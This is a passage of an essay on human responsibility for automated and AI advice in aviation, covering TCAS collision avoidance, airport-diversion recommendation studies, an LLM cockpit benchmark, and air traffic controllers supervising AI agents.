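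Airlines seem to leave gaps in this training. Pilots in *TCAS RA Survey* reported practising "crossing" advisories, which take an aircraft through the other's altitude, only about 30 per cent of the time. These advisories are probably the hardest to trust, because the crew must first fly towards the altitude of the aircraft they are trying to avoid.

A safety case that relies on both pilots responding within five seconds therefore assumes a response that many crews do not give. Airlines can use recorded flight data to check how their own crews perform. IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives guidance on this in *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*.

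### When the autopilot flies the advisory

Another remedy is to have the aircraft fly the manoeuvre instead of the pilot. Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly advisories automatically, partly because it feared that pilots would respond slowly or wrongly, according to an article on 50SkyShades. Airbus describes the function as a way to help crews follow advisories as well as possible, and gives them separate procedures for flying with and without it.

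When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, the pilot no longer has to start it within five seconds. Instead, she has to check that the aircraft is moving in the direction of the advisory and take over if it is not. This duty is easier when everything works, because her hesitation doesn't delay the manoeuvre. But it is a monitoring task she rarely performs, so she may be slow to notice a failure. She must also resist taking over when the automation is right.

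Pritchett and Fleming found signs of that last problem. Automatic execution increased the share of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced compliance during crossing climbs. Perhaps pilots saw their aircraft heading for the other aircraft's altitude and intervened. If so, pilots need at least as much training when automation flies the advisories as when they fly them by hand.

### What a pilot can check in a few seconds

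The Tupolev crew had plenty of information for such an emergency. They had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision and had seen its lights by the time of the traffic advisory. The display showed it at their own altitude.

Even so, BFU concluded that neither crew could have chosen an avoiding manoeuvre by sight when the advisories came, and that they could not have told whether their descent was working until it was too late. The aircraft were closing at about 365 metres a second. On a dark night at high altitude, without a horizon or other visual references, a crew cannot reliably estimate another aircraft's height or path.

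A pilot who receives "climb, climb" can check within five seconds that the spoken instruction matches the instrument, that no terrain or stall warning is active, and that the aircraft is able to climb. He can then check that its vertical speed reaches the green band. But he cannot tell whether climbing is better than descending, because that depends on the instruction in the other cockpit, which he cannot see. Looking out of the window can mislead him, because he may be looking at a different aircraft.

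Pilots can therefore be responsible for carrying out an advisory, but not for checking that TCAS has chosen the right one. That responsibility has to lie with the designers of its logic and the authorities who approve it.

### ACAS X and its neural networks

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS by hand as a large set of rules and thresholds. For its successor, ACAS X, they specify what they want to avoid, and a computer works out the best advisory for every situation. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the method.

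The designers describe an encounter by a *state*, which includes the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the time until they are closest and the advisory already in force. A probabilistic model gives the chance of moving from each state to every other, allowing for unpredictable manoeuvres and for pilots who respond late. The designers also assign costs, with a very high one for a near-collision and small ones for alerting or reversing an advisory. The expected cost of action *a* in state *s* is

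*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) min *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability of reaching the next state *s*′, and the minimum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. The computer uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of closest approach, and stores the resulting costs in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current state, looks up the costs and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

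Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. Forty seconds before a possible collision, most encounters will resolve themselves, so waiting has an expected penalty of 4. Alerting has an expected penalty of 11, which includes the small remaining risk of collision, so the system stays silent. At 25 seconds, the expected penalty is 30 for waiting and 12 for alerting, so the system alerts.

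The method makes the designers' assumptions explicit and can reduce unnecessary alerts, but its advice depends on how pilots are assumed to behave. If pilots are modelled as responding promptly but often do not, the table may recommend waiting too long, so the radar measurements matter to the design.

A computer calculates the ACAS X table from a model, so the system is neither hand-written like TCAS nor learned from examples. Researchers did use learning for ACAS Xu, a version for uncrewed aircraft. Its table needed about two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. In *Policy compression for aircraft collision avoidance systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to imitate such a table in a few megabytes.

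An imitation can be wrong somewhere between the points its designers have tested. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Reluplex* with a program that can prove a statement about every input in a defined range. They applied it to 45 small networks for ACAS Xu. One statement was that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close, straight ahead and approaching. They proved most of the statements they tried, but in one case the program found an input for which a network gave wrong advice.

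No pilot could have found that input in flight. Whether the instruction comes from a rule, a table or a neural network, the pilot gets the same two words and has the same five seconds to respond. A learned version would therefore leave the pilot's duty unchanged, but the provider and the regulator would have much more to prove. Proofs of this kind help, but they cover only the properties someone thought to specify.

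### Washington, January 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, in an accident that involved no machine-learning system. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

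The jet's crew could not have received a TCAS instruction to climb, because the jet was about to land and the collision happened at roughly 300 feet. To prevent dangerous manoeuvres near the ground, TCAS issues no resolution advisories to an aircraft descending below about 900 feet, according to the limits that BFU listed for the Überlingen aircraft. The NTSB's 2025 preliminary report recorded that the crew heard "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. Pilots are meant to respond to that warning by looking for the other aircraft, without manoeuvring.

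Separation depended instead on the helicopter crew. They had told the controller that they could see the jet and had asked for *visual separation*, under which a pilot is responsible for keeping clear of another aircraft by eye. They had the authority to turn, slow down or stop. But they had to pick out the right set of lights at night, near a busy airport and a brightly lit city, and then judge the jet's path. The Überlingen crew had failed to judge the Boeing's path even with better visibility and a traffic display.

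The helicopter crew also contributed by flying above the published altitude for their route, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. The article also lists a blocked radio transmission to the helicopter and the limitations of both aircraft's collision-avoidance systems as contributing factors. Because of the blocked call, the controller and the crew were working from different information, as at Überlingen.

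The NTSB's probable cause for the DCA midair collision begins with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route "in close proximity to a runway approach path" (AIN, *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision*, 2026). AVweb adds that the route had no procedural protections to compensate. Wood's *NTSB Final Report* (2026) also lists the limits of visual separation among the findings.

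This order is right. A pilot's eyesight can be a useful extra safeguard where routes are far apart, but here a single misidentification could lead to a collision, at a height where the machine's last safeguard was switched off by design.

One of the NTSB's main recommendations is that aircraft carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* explains that pilots can see those aircraft on a display. This would have given the helicopter crew a way to check which aircraft they were looking at, but it would not have moved the route, which only the FAA could do. According to AVweb, the NTSB found that the weaknesses had been visible in safety data long before the accident, so the FAA had years to act on them, far longer than the seconds available to the helicopter crew.

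## AI advice in the cockpit: can the pilot check it in time?

A pilot who hears "climb, climb" has five seconds to react and should obey. But when software suggests where to land after an engine failure, the crew usually have minutes and may have information that the software lacks, so they should judge the advice before acting on it.

A good example is a *diversion*, when a flight cannot reach its destination and the crew have to choose another airport. On EASA's scale, a machine-learning system that ranks the airports would be Level 1B, which leaves the pilot with full authority. Whether the pilot can answer for the choice therefore depends on the pilot's information and practical ability.

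### What checking a recommendation takes

The most detailed evidence comes from *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), a simulator study that gave 32 professional pilots different kinds of diversion software. In comments made mostly while using it, 17 pilots wanted to know exactly what the displayed figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the stopping margin allowed for the technical failure. Only three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport. To check a recommendation, pilots first need to know whether its inputs fit their aircraft in its current condition.

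Pilots also have to consider what the software's advice leaves out. A list of three recommended airports doesn't show that the software lacked data on a factor, such as how many other aircraft are heading to the same place. A pilot can notice this gap only by thinking about the problem independently.

Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which displaying the system's confidence helped people rely on its advice more appropriately. But a model can be wrong with high confidence. Explanations have had mixed results and have sometimes led even experts to trust bad advice.

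Checking the AI's advice takes time away from the crew's other work. One pilot is flying while the other runs checklists and watches the aircraft's systems. If checking the advice takes as long as making the decision without it, the crew gain little from the system and will be tempted to skip the check.

### Thirty-two pilots and three diversions

The participants worked for four German airlines. Thirty were first officers and two were captains, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each flew alone in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320. A tablet beside it listed the surrounding airports, with their runways and weather, the flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Zhang and colleagues assigned eight pilots to each of four versions:

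- The *baseline* version showed the list without any advice, and only after an emergency had begun.
- The *recommendation* version also waited for an emergency, then marked up to three airports as the best choices.
- *Continuous support* was available throughout the flight. It highlighted possible problems in yellow and red but never recommended an airport.
- The *combined* version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

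The recommendations came from a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not from a learned system. The formula weighed so many criteria that pilots would have struggled to see why it ranked an airport first, as they would with a neural network. A learned system could also make mistakes that a formula would not, so the study may understate how hard a learned system's advice would be to check.

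All the pilots faced the same three emergencies in the same order. When an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, the system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good choice, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea north of Tenerife, the system recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. Four other pilots had said in a preparatory discussion that they would prefer Faro or Tenerife, but in the simulator 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no advice.

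In the last scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but Hanover was running out of space because other flights bound for Hamburg would be diverting there too. The system had no traffic data. The researchers had told the pilots that it ignored everything not shown in the table, and they counted choosing Hanover without considering traffic as over-reliance.

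| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendation | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The difference between the baseline and recommendation groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), but the groups were so small that the sixfold increase is very uncertain. Part of the increase comes from two baseline pilots who chose Berlin because it was closer and hardly discussed Hanover, so they avoided the trap without noticing it. The results also do not establish that continuous support reduces over-reliance, because the same test gives a *p*-value of about 0.16 for the difference between the recommendation and combined groups.

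The scenario was not urgent, so lack of time cannot explain these errors. The pilots also had full authority, knew that the software covered only what was in the table, and could have asked air traffic control about Hanover. Most of the recommendation group had a plausible answer in front of them and did not look for what it left out. The two who thought of traffic had both set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

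Highlights could also mislead pilots. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Baseline pilots dismissed the wet runway or didn't mention it, but many who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the braking conditions acceptable.

Recommendations also did not always speed up decisions. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three kinds of support decided an average of 85 to 119 seconds sooner than the baseline group. In the medical emergency, the most urgent scenario, recommendations alone did not clearly save time. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.073). Many of them had already settled on Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, so the recommendation only had to confirm their plan.

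An airline crew has two pilots, and a colleague might have asked about the traffic. The study also included only one recommendation designed to trick pilots in this way, so it cannot show how often crews would miss bad advice on real flights. It does show that experienced professionals can miss such advice under easy conditions.

### Pilots' confidence in their own monitoring

Pilots may not realise that they are prone to automation bias. *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) reports interviews with four pilots who averaged 9,230 flight hours. The pilots said they had no difficulty monitoring automation, and the question irritated some of them. The researchers advised caution about these answers because a large body of research has found complacency and automation bias.

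The four pilots also worried about "clumsy automation", which saves work when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot. If an assistant's suggestions didn't fit the situation, a busy crew could be left dismissing them. The pilots wanted an explanation when the system's advice differed from their own view, which assumes they had already formed one.

Most experiments on AI advice have used simple, artificial tasks and people without professional training, so they are a poor guide to airline crews. But Zhang, Feger and colleagues found their result consistent with an earlier study by Smith and colleagues of people using flight-planning tools. Pilots can also err by rejecting good advice, as Pritchett and Fleming's participants may have done when the autopilot flew a crossing climb.

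### What AeroCopilotBench measures

If pilots cannot be relied on to catch bad advice, the quality of the advice matters more. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well large language models, the technology behind chatbots, carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit.

The model takes the role of the pilot monitoring. It receives an instruction from the pilot flying, reads the instruments and sets switches through software commands. The simulated aircraft responds only if the necessary conditions are met. For example, an engine won't restart until the model completes the required fuel and ignition steps.

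The 73 tasks come from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. They include 259 safety constraints, such as not opening the cabin vents before a fire is out. A run fails if the model misses any goal or breaks any constraint, even if it corrects the violation later. The researchers ran each task three times with each of 12 models, without giving them the emergency checklists.

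| Model | Safe and complete runs | Tasks completed safely all three times | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (lowest score) | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

In two-thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals but left something else undone. Such omissions are hard for a pilot to catch because nothing wrong appears on the screen. The models were also inconsistent. In 31 per cent of model-task pairs, some of the three runs succeeded and others failed, so a pilot who had seen a model handle an emergency correctly could not assume it would do so again.

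Some mistakes came with a plausible reason. After an electrical fire, one DeepSeek model left the standby battery off because the fire procedure had included turning it off, although the handbook required turning it back on. Qwen3.7-Max treated an active fire warning as left over from a fire that was already out. Several models gave similar mistaken reasons in four types of emergency. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40 per cent of runs on tasks involving those emergencies, compared with 80 per cent on comparison tasks.

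In AeroCopilotBench, the pilot flying gives the opening instruction and never intervenes afterwards, and the model operates the switches itself instead of advising someone. A score of 72.6 per cent therefore measures the model's performance, but not a real crew's ability to catch its errors. A commercial product might do better, since its developers could give it the checklists.

A better model could give the pilot less practice at catching mistakes. A pilot who has accepted hundreds of good recommendations may stop checking them, and one who accepted every recommendation would score 0 on ResQu despite having the final say.

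### "The pilot remains the decision-maker"

Many airlines teach a decision method called FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The dash marks a pause for reflection before the decision. The Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial has named an AI system after the method. According to AVweb, FOR-DEC AI helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says "the pilot remains the decision-maker" and that crews will be able to trace the system's reasoning.

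FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in EASA's "AI Olympics" in September 2026. Companies entered by completing a questionnaire, and EASA accepted concepts as well as products, so a place in the final is not a safety approval.

Kairos Aeroespacial's undated brochure, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, promises "auditable decisions" and refers to validation in "our A350 Full Flight Simulator", but gives no crew numbers, scenarios or results. In October 2025 the company was still looking for investors in an A350 simulator centre, according to its *Investment Opportunity* (2025). Until the company publishes trial data, its validation claim deserves little weight.

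The claim that the pilot is the decision-maker is true if it means the pilot can refuse the advice. By that standard, the six pilots who followed the recommendation to Hanover were also the decision-makers. But the claim supports the pilot's responsibility only if crews given bad advice notice the problem about as often as crews without advice think of it. Kairós could test this by giving some crews advice that omits an important factor and others no advice.

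FOR-DEC AI could do better than the system that recommended Hanover if it helps crews gather facts and leaves the choice to them. The brochure describes the decision step as "Select optimal response strategy" but doesn't specify whether the software or the crew selects it.

Another company, Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026), says its new AI engine, Airflow, will show the inputs, constraints, alternatives and uncertainty behind every recommendation. That is much of what a pilot needs to check a recommendation, but so far it is only a vendor's promise. The company also says customers can use Airflow with "as much or as little human control over key decisions" as they need. An airline could therefore choose how much to leave its pilots to decide.

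### Traffic detection and its certification

An alert about nearby traffic is easier to check than a choice of airport. PilotEye, developed by the Swiss company Daedalean and the US avionics maker Avidyne, uses cameras and neural networks to find other aircraft, including gliders that don't broadcast their position. The networks do not change in flight and always give the same output for the same input, according to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*. The pilot can look where the alert points, or zoom in on the detected traffic on a tablet, according to Aerospace Testing International.

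This check reveals false alerts but not missed aircraft. If the system fails to detect a glider, the pilot has no alert to check, so she has to keep looking outside, which she may do less carefully after months of accurate warnings. The cameras also perform worse in poor visibility, when the pilot is least able to spot what they miss. It is reasonable to hold a pilot responsible for how she responds to an alert, but unfair to expect her to find everything the cameras miss.

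PilotEye's certification has repeatedly taken longer than expected. Avidyne applied in December 2021, according to Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that approval was likely by early 2025. After the project had passed two of four audits, AIN (2025) gave the expected date as the end of 2025. In October 2025, AOPA reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation.

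CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, then said an AI-based traffic detection system might gain approval early in 2026. That was another forecast, so an operator should treat PilotEye as uncertified unless the FAA or EASA confirms its approval.

### Smoke, a short runway and two ways to be blamed

Suppose an electrical fault fills an airliner's rear galley with smoke and disables some of the spoilers, the wing panels that help slow the aircraft after landing. The details and figures in this example are invented.

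Airport A is 12 minutes behind the aircraft and has a wet 2,200 m runway. Airport B is 24 minutes ahead and has a 3,300 m runway. An AI system recommends airport A and shows a stopping margin of 400 m there. The captain wonders whether that margin allows for the lost spoilers.

With working spoilers the aircraft would stop in 1,800 m, but the spoiler fault increases that by 30 per cent, to 2,340 m. The aircraft would run 140 m off the end of the runway at A but would have 960 m to spare at B.

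The calculation takes 90 seconds. However, the captain is flying and the first officer needs three minutes to finish the smoke checklist, so they get the answer after four and a half minutes. Where the aircraft goes in the meantime affects when it can land:

| What the crew do | If A proves long enough | If A proves too short |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A without checking | Land at A after 12 min | Overrun at A after 12 min |
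| Turn towards A and check on the way | Land at A after 12 min | Land at B after 33 min |
| Continue towards B while checking | Land at A after 21 min | Land at B after 24 min |
| Go to B without checking | Land at B after 24 min | Land at B after 24 min |

If the captain accepts the advice and overruns the runway, her critics can say that she knew about the spoilers and had the final decision. If she goes to B and the smoke injures passengers during the extra 12 minutes, they can point out that she rejected the system's advice to land sooner without a calculation to justify it. B was the better choice, but she could not have shown that at the time.

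She can fly to either airport, so this is not a responsibility-authority double bind, but she lacks one piece of information. If she continues towards B while the first officer works it out, she loses nine of the 12 minutes that A could have saved.

### A display, a record and a rule

The most useful change would be for the software to include the failed spoilers in its calculation. If it could not, it should display "spoiler fault not included" beside the margin. It should also show what other data it lacks and why it ranked the nearest alternatives lower. The captain could then reject A within seconds.

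Continuous support during the cruise might have alerted the crew to A's short runway before the smoke appeared. This support would not be enough alone, because Zhang and colleagues found that an emergency could disrupt the preparation. While pilots spent several minutes securing a failed engine, the aircraft kept moving, so they had to reassess their options.

A fair record would preserve what the screen showed, which data were missing, what else the crew were doing and any reasons they gave aloud. A log that contained only "recommendation rejected" would make the captain look reckless. Jeppesen ForeFlight's promised record of each recommendation could supply some of this information, but it would help the crew only if they could read it during the emergency.

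The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, objects to "black box" systems that nobody can follow. The crew in this case need something simpler, a rule that defines "the pilot decides" as specific actions they have time to perform. The airline could require them to name their own preferred airport before seeing the recommendation, confirm that the system is working from the right failure, and read the list of missing data. A crew that took these steps would have met its duty, whether it accepted or rejected the advice. The provider would be responsible for the calculation and for disclosing its gaps, and the airline would be responsible for the crew's training and workload.

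Requiring crews to follow the advice, as they must with TCAS, would be a mistake. No other crew's safety depends on this captain choosing A, and she may know something the software does not take into account.

Naming an airport first would take time, and crews might soon do it mechanically. The airline should therefore test the procedure in a simulator with full two-pilot crews, hide several faulty recommendations among many good ones, and compare the results with those of crews who receive no recommendation.

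## Air traffic controllers supervising AI agents

Air traffic controllers today use tools that predict flight paths and flag *conflicts*, which are pairs of aircraft that will come too close if nobody acts, but the controllers work out for themselves what instructions to give. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas et al., 2026) reports that no system in operation automates this decision.

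An AI agent would make the decision and send the instruction to the pilot. The controller would watch and step in if the agent made a mistake, but would still be responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. Homola, Martin and colleagues explored a similar NASA concept in which conventional automation found and resolved conflicts while the controller supervised it.

*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes two likely arrangements. In the first, an agent controls a sector, or block of airspace, and a human controller supervises the agent. In the second, the human controls the sector and the agent recommends actions. An agent that contains a machine-learning model would probably be Level 2 on EASA's scale in the first arrangement and Level 1B in the second. EASA holds the end user accountable at both levels.

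A supervising controller's duty can be written as an action an observer could check. When the agent fails to separate two aircraft, the controller must send an instruction that separates them in time. She has the authority to do this if she can override the agent, but it is harder to establish whether she would notice the failure and act soon enough.

### An exam for trainee controllers

Carvell and colleagues first asked how well agents control traffic. They work on Project Bluebird, a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, a UK air navigation service provider. The project has built a *digital twin* of UK airspace, a computer simulation in which software can direct the aircraft.

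The researchers used the exam from NATS's five-month basic course, which follows requirements set by the UK regulator. Trainees control traffic in about 30 simulated exercises set in a fictional sector called Medway. The agents could practise on copies of these exercises, but the researchers hid the exam exercises from them, as the college does with trainees.

The exam tested two prototypes, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree based on interviews with experts and on training materials. Falcon plans a route and a series of altitudes for each aircraft, then uses an optimisation algorithm to adjust the plans until they are safe and efficient. Neither learned its behaviour from data, so both are closer to conventional automation, although the researchers call them AI agents.

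Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises. An instructor watched each run, graded every competency on a four-point scale and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then read the reports together and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, an agent needed a satisfactory result in every competency.

| Competency | In scope | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
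|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Yes | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Yes | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Partly | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Communication | No | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Human factors | No | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

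Neither agent passed. Hawk improved a good deal between the two rounds, after its developers used the instructors' comments to make it identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance.

Both agents failed on safety, although they kept all the aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Trainees must also learn to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. For example, a controller can stop a climbing aircraft 1,000 feet below another instead of letting it continue and planning to turn it later. The assessor found that Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and did not ensure separation in six cases.

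If the agent stops working after giving an instruction that relies on a later turn to keep two aircraft apart, the supervising controller inherits a conflict and has to find it in time. She doesn't need to intervene to keep them apart if the instruction ensures separation on its own.

### What a pass would leave unknown

A pass would have shown that an agent had mastered the basics in a simplified sector. A human trainee who passes this course still needs more training and must qualify on a particular sector before controlling it.

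The exam also left out several parts of the job. The researchers fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance and gave every aircraft a working transponder. The agents sent instructions as text and could send several at once, whereas only one person can usefully speak on a radio frequency at a time. The agents also did not have to check that pilots had repeated instructions correctly. In a real operations room, somebody would have to do this work, and it would probably fall to the supervisor unless the provider automated it too.

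No controller supervised the agents during the exam. The instructors watched them closely, but only to grade them, and never had to decide whether to intervene.

At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Their agreement was well above chance and no worse for agents than for people. Still, these specialists were looking for faults in half-hour runs, and they sometimes disagreed. A supervisor would have to make similar judgements in time to act on them, perhaps after hours of faultless work by the agent.

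Supervision can work even when an agent is imperfect. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), an earlier study of UK controllers, found that they worked safely with imperfect tools as long as they could recognise when a tool was unreliable and knew how to work around it. Procter and Rouncefield saw controllers in two UK operations rooms do this by learning from colleagues which unusual cases to check, comparing one tool with another, and drawing on their understanding of how each tool works. Controllers are also trained never to rely on tools alone.

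Supervisors would find it harder to learn which faults to watch for in an agent whose developers keep changing it. In January 2025, a supervisor would have learned to watch whether Hawk got aircraft to the agreed altitude before they left the sector. By August, Hawk did this every time in the exam, so she would have been checking for a fault it no longer showed. An update could also introduce a fault she had no reason to expect. The provider should tell controllers how each new version behaves differently, and the deployer should give them time to practise with it.

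### The "Keeping an Eye on AI" framework

Studying the supervisor requires a list of what supervision depends on. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides one for AI systems in general. It counts oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person at the screen is not enough.

The framework sets three conditions for monitoring. The relevant signs must be available in time, the person must be able to notice them, and she must interpret them correctly. Intervention has two more conditions. The person must be capable of acting, which includes having permission, skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation. The action must also be feasible, given the effort, cost and time it takes. For example, a controller may spot a conflict and have permission to override the agent, but the intervention is not feasible if the aircraft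 cannot turn soon enough.

Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to four fields, including air traffic control. Their example describes controllers working with AI that predicts traffic and recommends ways to resolve conflicts:

- *Competence.* Controllers are highly trained in managing traffic and know their local airspace well. They have also had some training on the AI system, including its known limitations.
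- *Discretion.* They can accept, change or reject a recommendation, ask a pilot or colleague to verify it, or switch off a malfunctioning function and work manually.
- *Responsibilities.* Controllers monitor the AI and prevent incidents in their own sectors. Their supervisors watch for problems across several sectors and can merge or split sectors to even out the work.
- *Organisation.* Engineers and experienced controllers look for patterns in the system's errors, while compliance staff check that it meets the regulations and can suspend it.

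In their air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as largely effective. They write that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" there, and that many organisations have basic backup systems that controllers can use to land all the aircraft if the main system fails. However, they also note that a controller and her supervisor may be unclear about who is responsible for what, and that controllers may have too much work to monitor the AI properly.

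Gaube and colleagues' positive assessment is too generous for a sector run by an agent. It comes from a template that specialists filled in to show how the framework works, and it reports no test of controllers. Present-day experience also comes from controllers who make the decisions themselves and so already know the traffic when a tool fails. Even then, the controller at Überlingen was too busy to use the authority he had. Elsewhere in the paper, Gaube and colleagues are more cautious and share Pritchett's concerns about passive monitoring and fading skills.

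The example's main measure of success, the number and severity of safety incidents, is also weak. If an agent rarely fails, an air navigation service provider could go for years without an incident and still not know whether its controllers would catch the next failure. The system logs that Gaube and colleagues describe would help, because they also record errors that cause no harm. Simulator trials with deliberate failures would test more directly whether controllers catch them.

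### How controllers respond to advice

The MAHALO project tested how controllers respond to a machine's solutions. It was part of SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, two of whom they excluded because of faulty data.

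Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same people supervised an agent that handled the routine work and advised them how to turn one of two aircraft on a collision course. The advice came in three versions:

- A *personal* version matched the way that controller had resolved similar conflicts.
- A *group* version came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
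- An *optimised* version came from a learning program that ignored controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

The researchers also varied how much explanation the display gave. It showed the new heading alone, with a diagram of which headings were safe, or with both the diagram and a written reason.

Controllers did not consistently prefer advice that matched their own habits. Of the three versions of the advice, they agreed most with the optimised one in one Italian scenario and least with it in one Swedish scenario. The optimised advice differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and had a target separation of about 7 nautical miles, while in Sweden it came later and the target was more than 10.

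The personal advice also matched each controller only roughly, because most controllers did not always solve the same conflict the same way. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable network for each controller, so they built the personal advice from patterns in the recorded solutions.

More explanation had no significant overall effect on controllers' responses, but it seemed to help them see whether the advice kept aircraft as far apart as they liked. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, the half of the group whose usual distance was closest to the optimised advice typically left the advised distance unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. Westin and colleagues sensibly conclude that an explanation should help a controller make an informed decision, whether or not she accepts the advice.

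Accepting advice is a poor measure of oversight. In these scenarios, the optimised advice aimed for more than the 5 nautical miles taught on NATS's course, so the controllers were mostly disagreeing about style. The experiment did not test whether they would notice unsafe advice or take over from a failed agent. A personalised agent could make bad advice harder to notice, because it may copy a controller's mistakes along with her habits.

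Advice also creates work. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of MAHALO, points out that a controller has to understand the advice and compare it with her own plan. In its example, controllers would turn each of two aircraft slightly, but the system always proposed turning only one.

### Noticing a conflict that automation has missed

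The best experiment here on taking over from automation used students instead of controllers. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, trained 204 students to manage a simulated sector that usually contained about eight aircraft. The students then worked three 30-minute sessions with help from conventional automation.

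For half of the students, the automation highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to work out which pairs would come too close and then act. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups, it missed six of the 30 conflicts while the display still indicated that it was active.

Students with the more capable automation took longer to resolve the missed conflicts. This fits an earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. As Griffiths and colleagues summarise it, when automation takes over more of a task, people's workload falls and routine performance improves, but they understand the situation less well and perform worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Griffiths and colleagues note that some studies have not found it.

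Students caught fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed when their workload was higher than usual for them or when they were more tired. They caught more when they trusted the automation more than usual, although an earlier experiment by the same team had found that increased trust slowed people down. It is therefore too early to tell controllers that distrusting an agent will make them better supervisors.

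The students' reaction times are weak evidence of how fast a professional would respond. Real controllers are far more skilled, but they would also manage more traffic, and an approved agent would have to fail much less often than one time in five. Rare failures are probably harder to notice because the controller has less reason to expect them. The comparison between the two kinds of automation is more useful because it suggests that making the decisions themselves helps people step in quickly.

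### Taking over sixteen aircraft

Suppose an AI agent has been controlling a sector with 16 aircraft for an hour when it stops sending instructions. Three pairs of aircraft will lose their minimum separation after 4, 5 and 6 minutes unless someone acts. The timings are invented, but *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a simulation with similar traffic, which had more than 15 aircraft and up to three conflicts at once.

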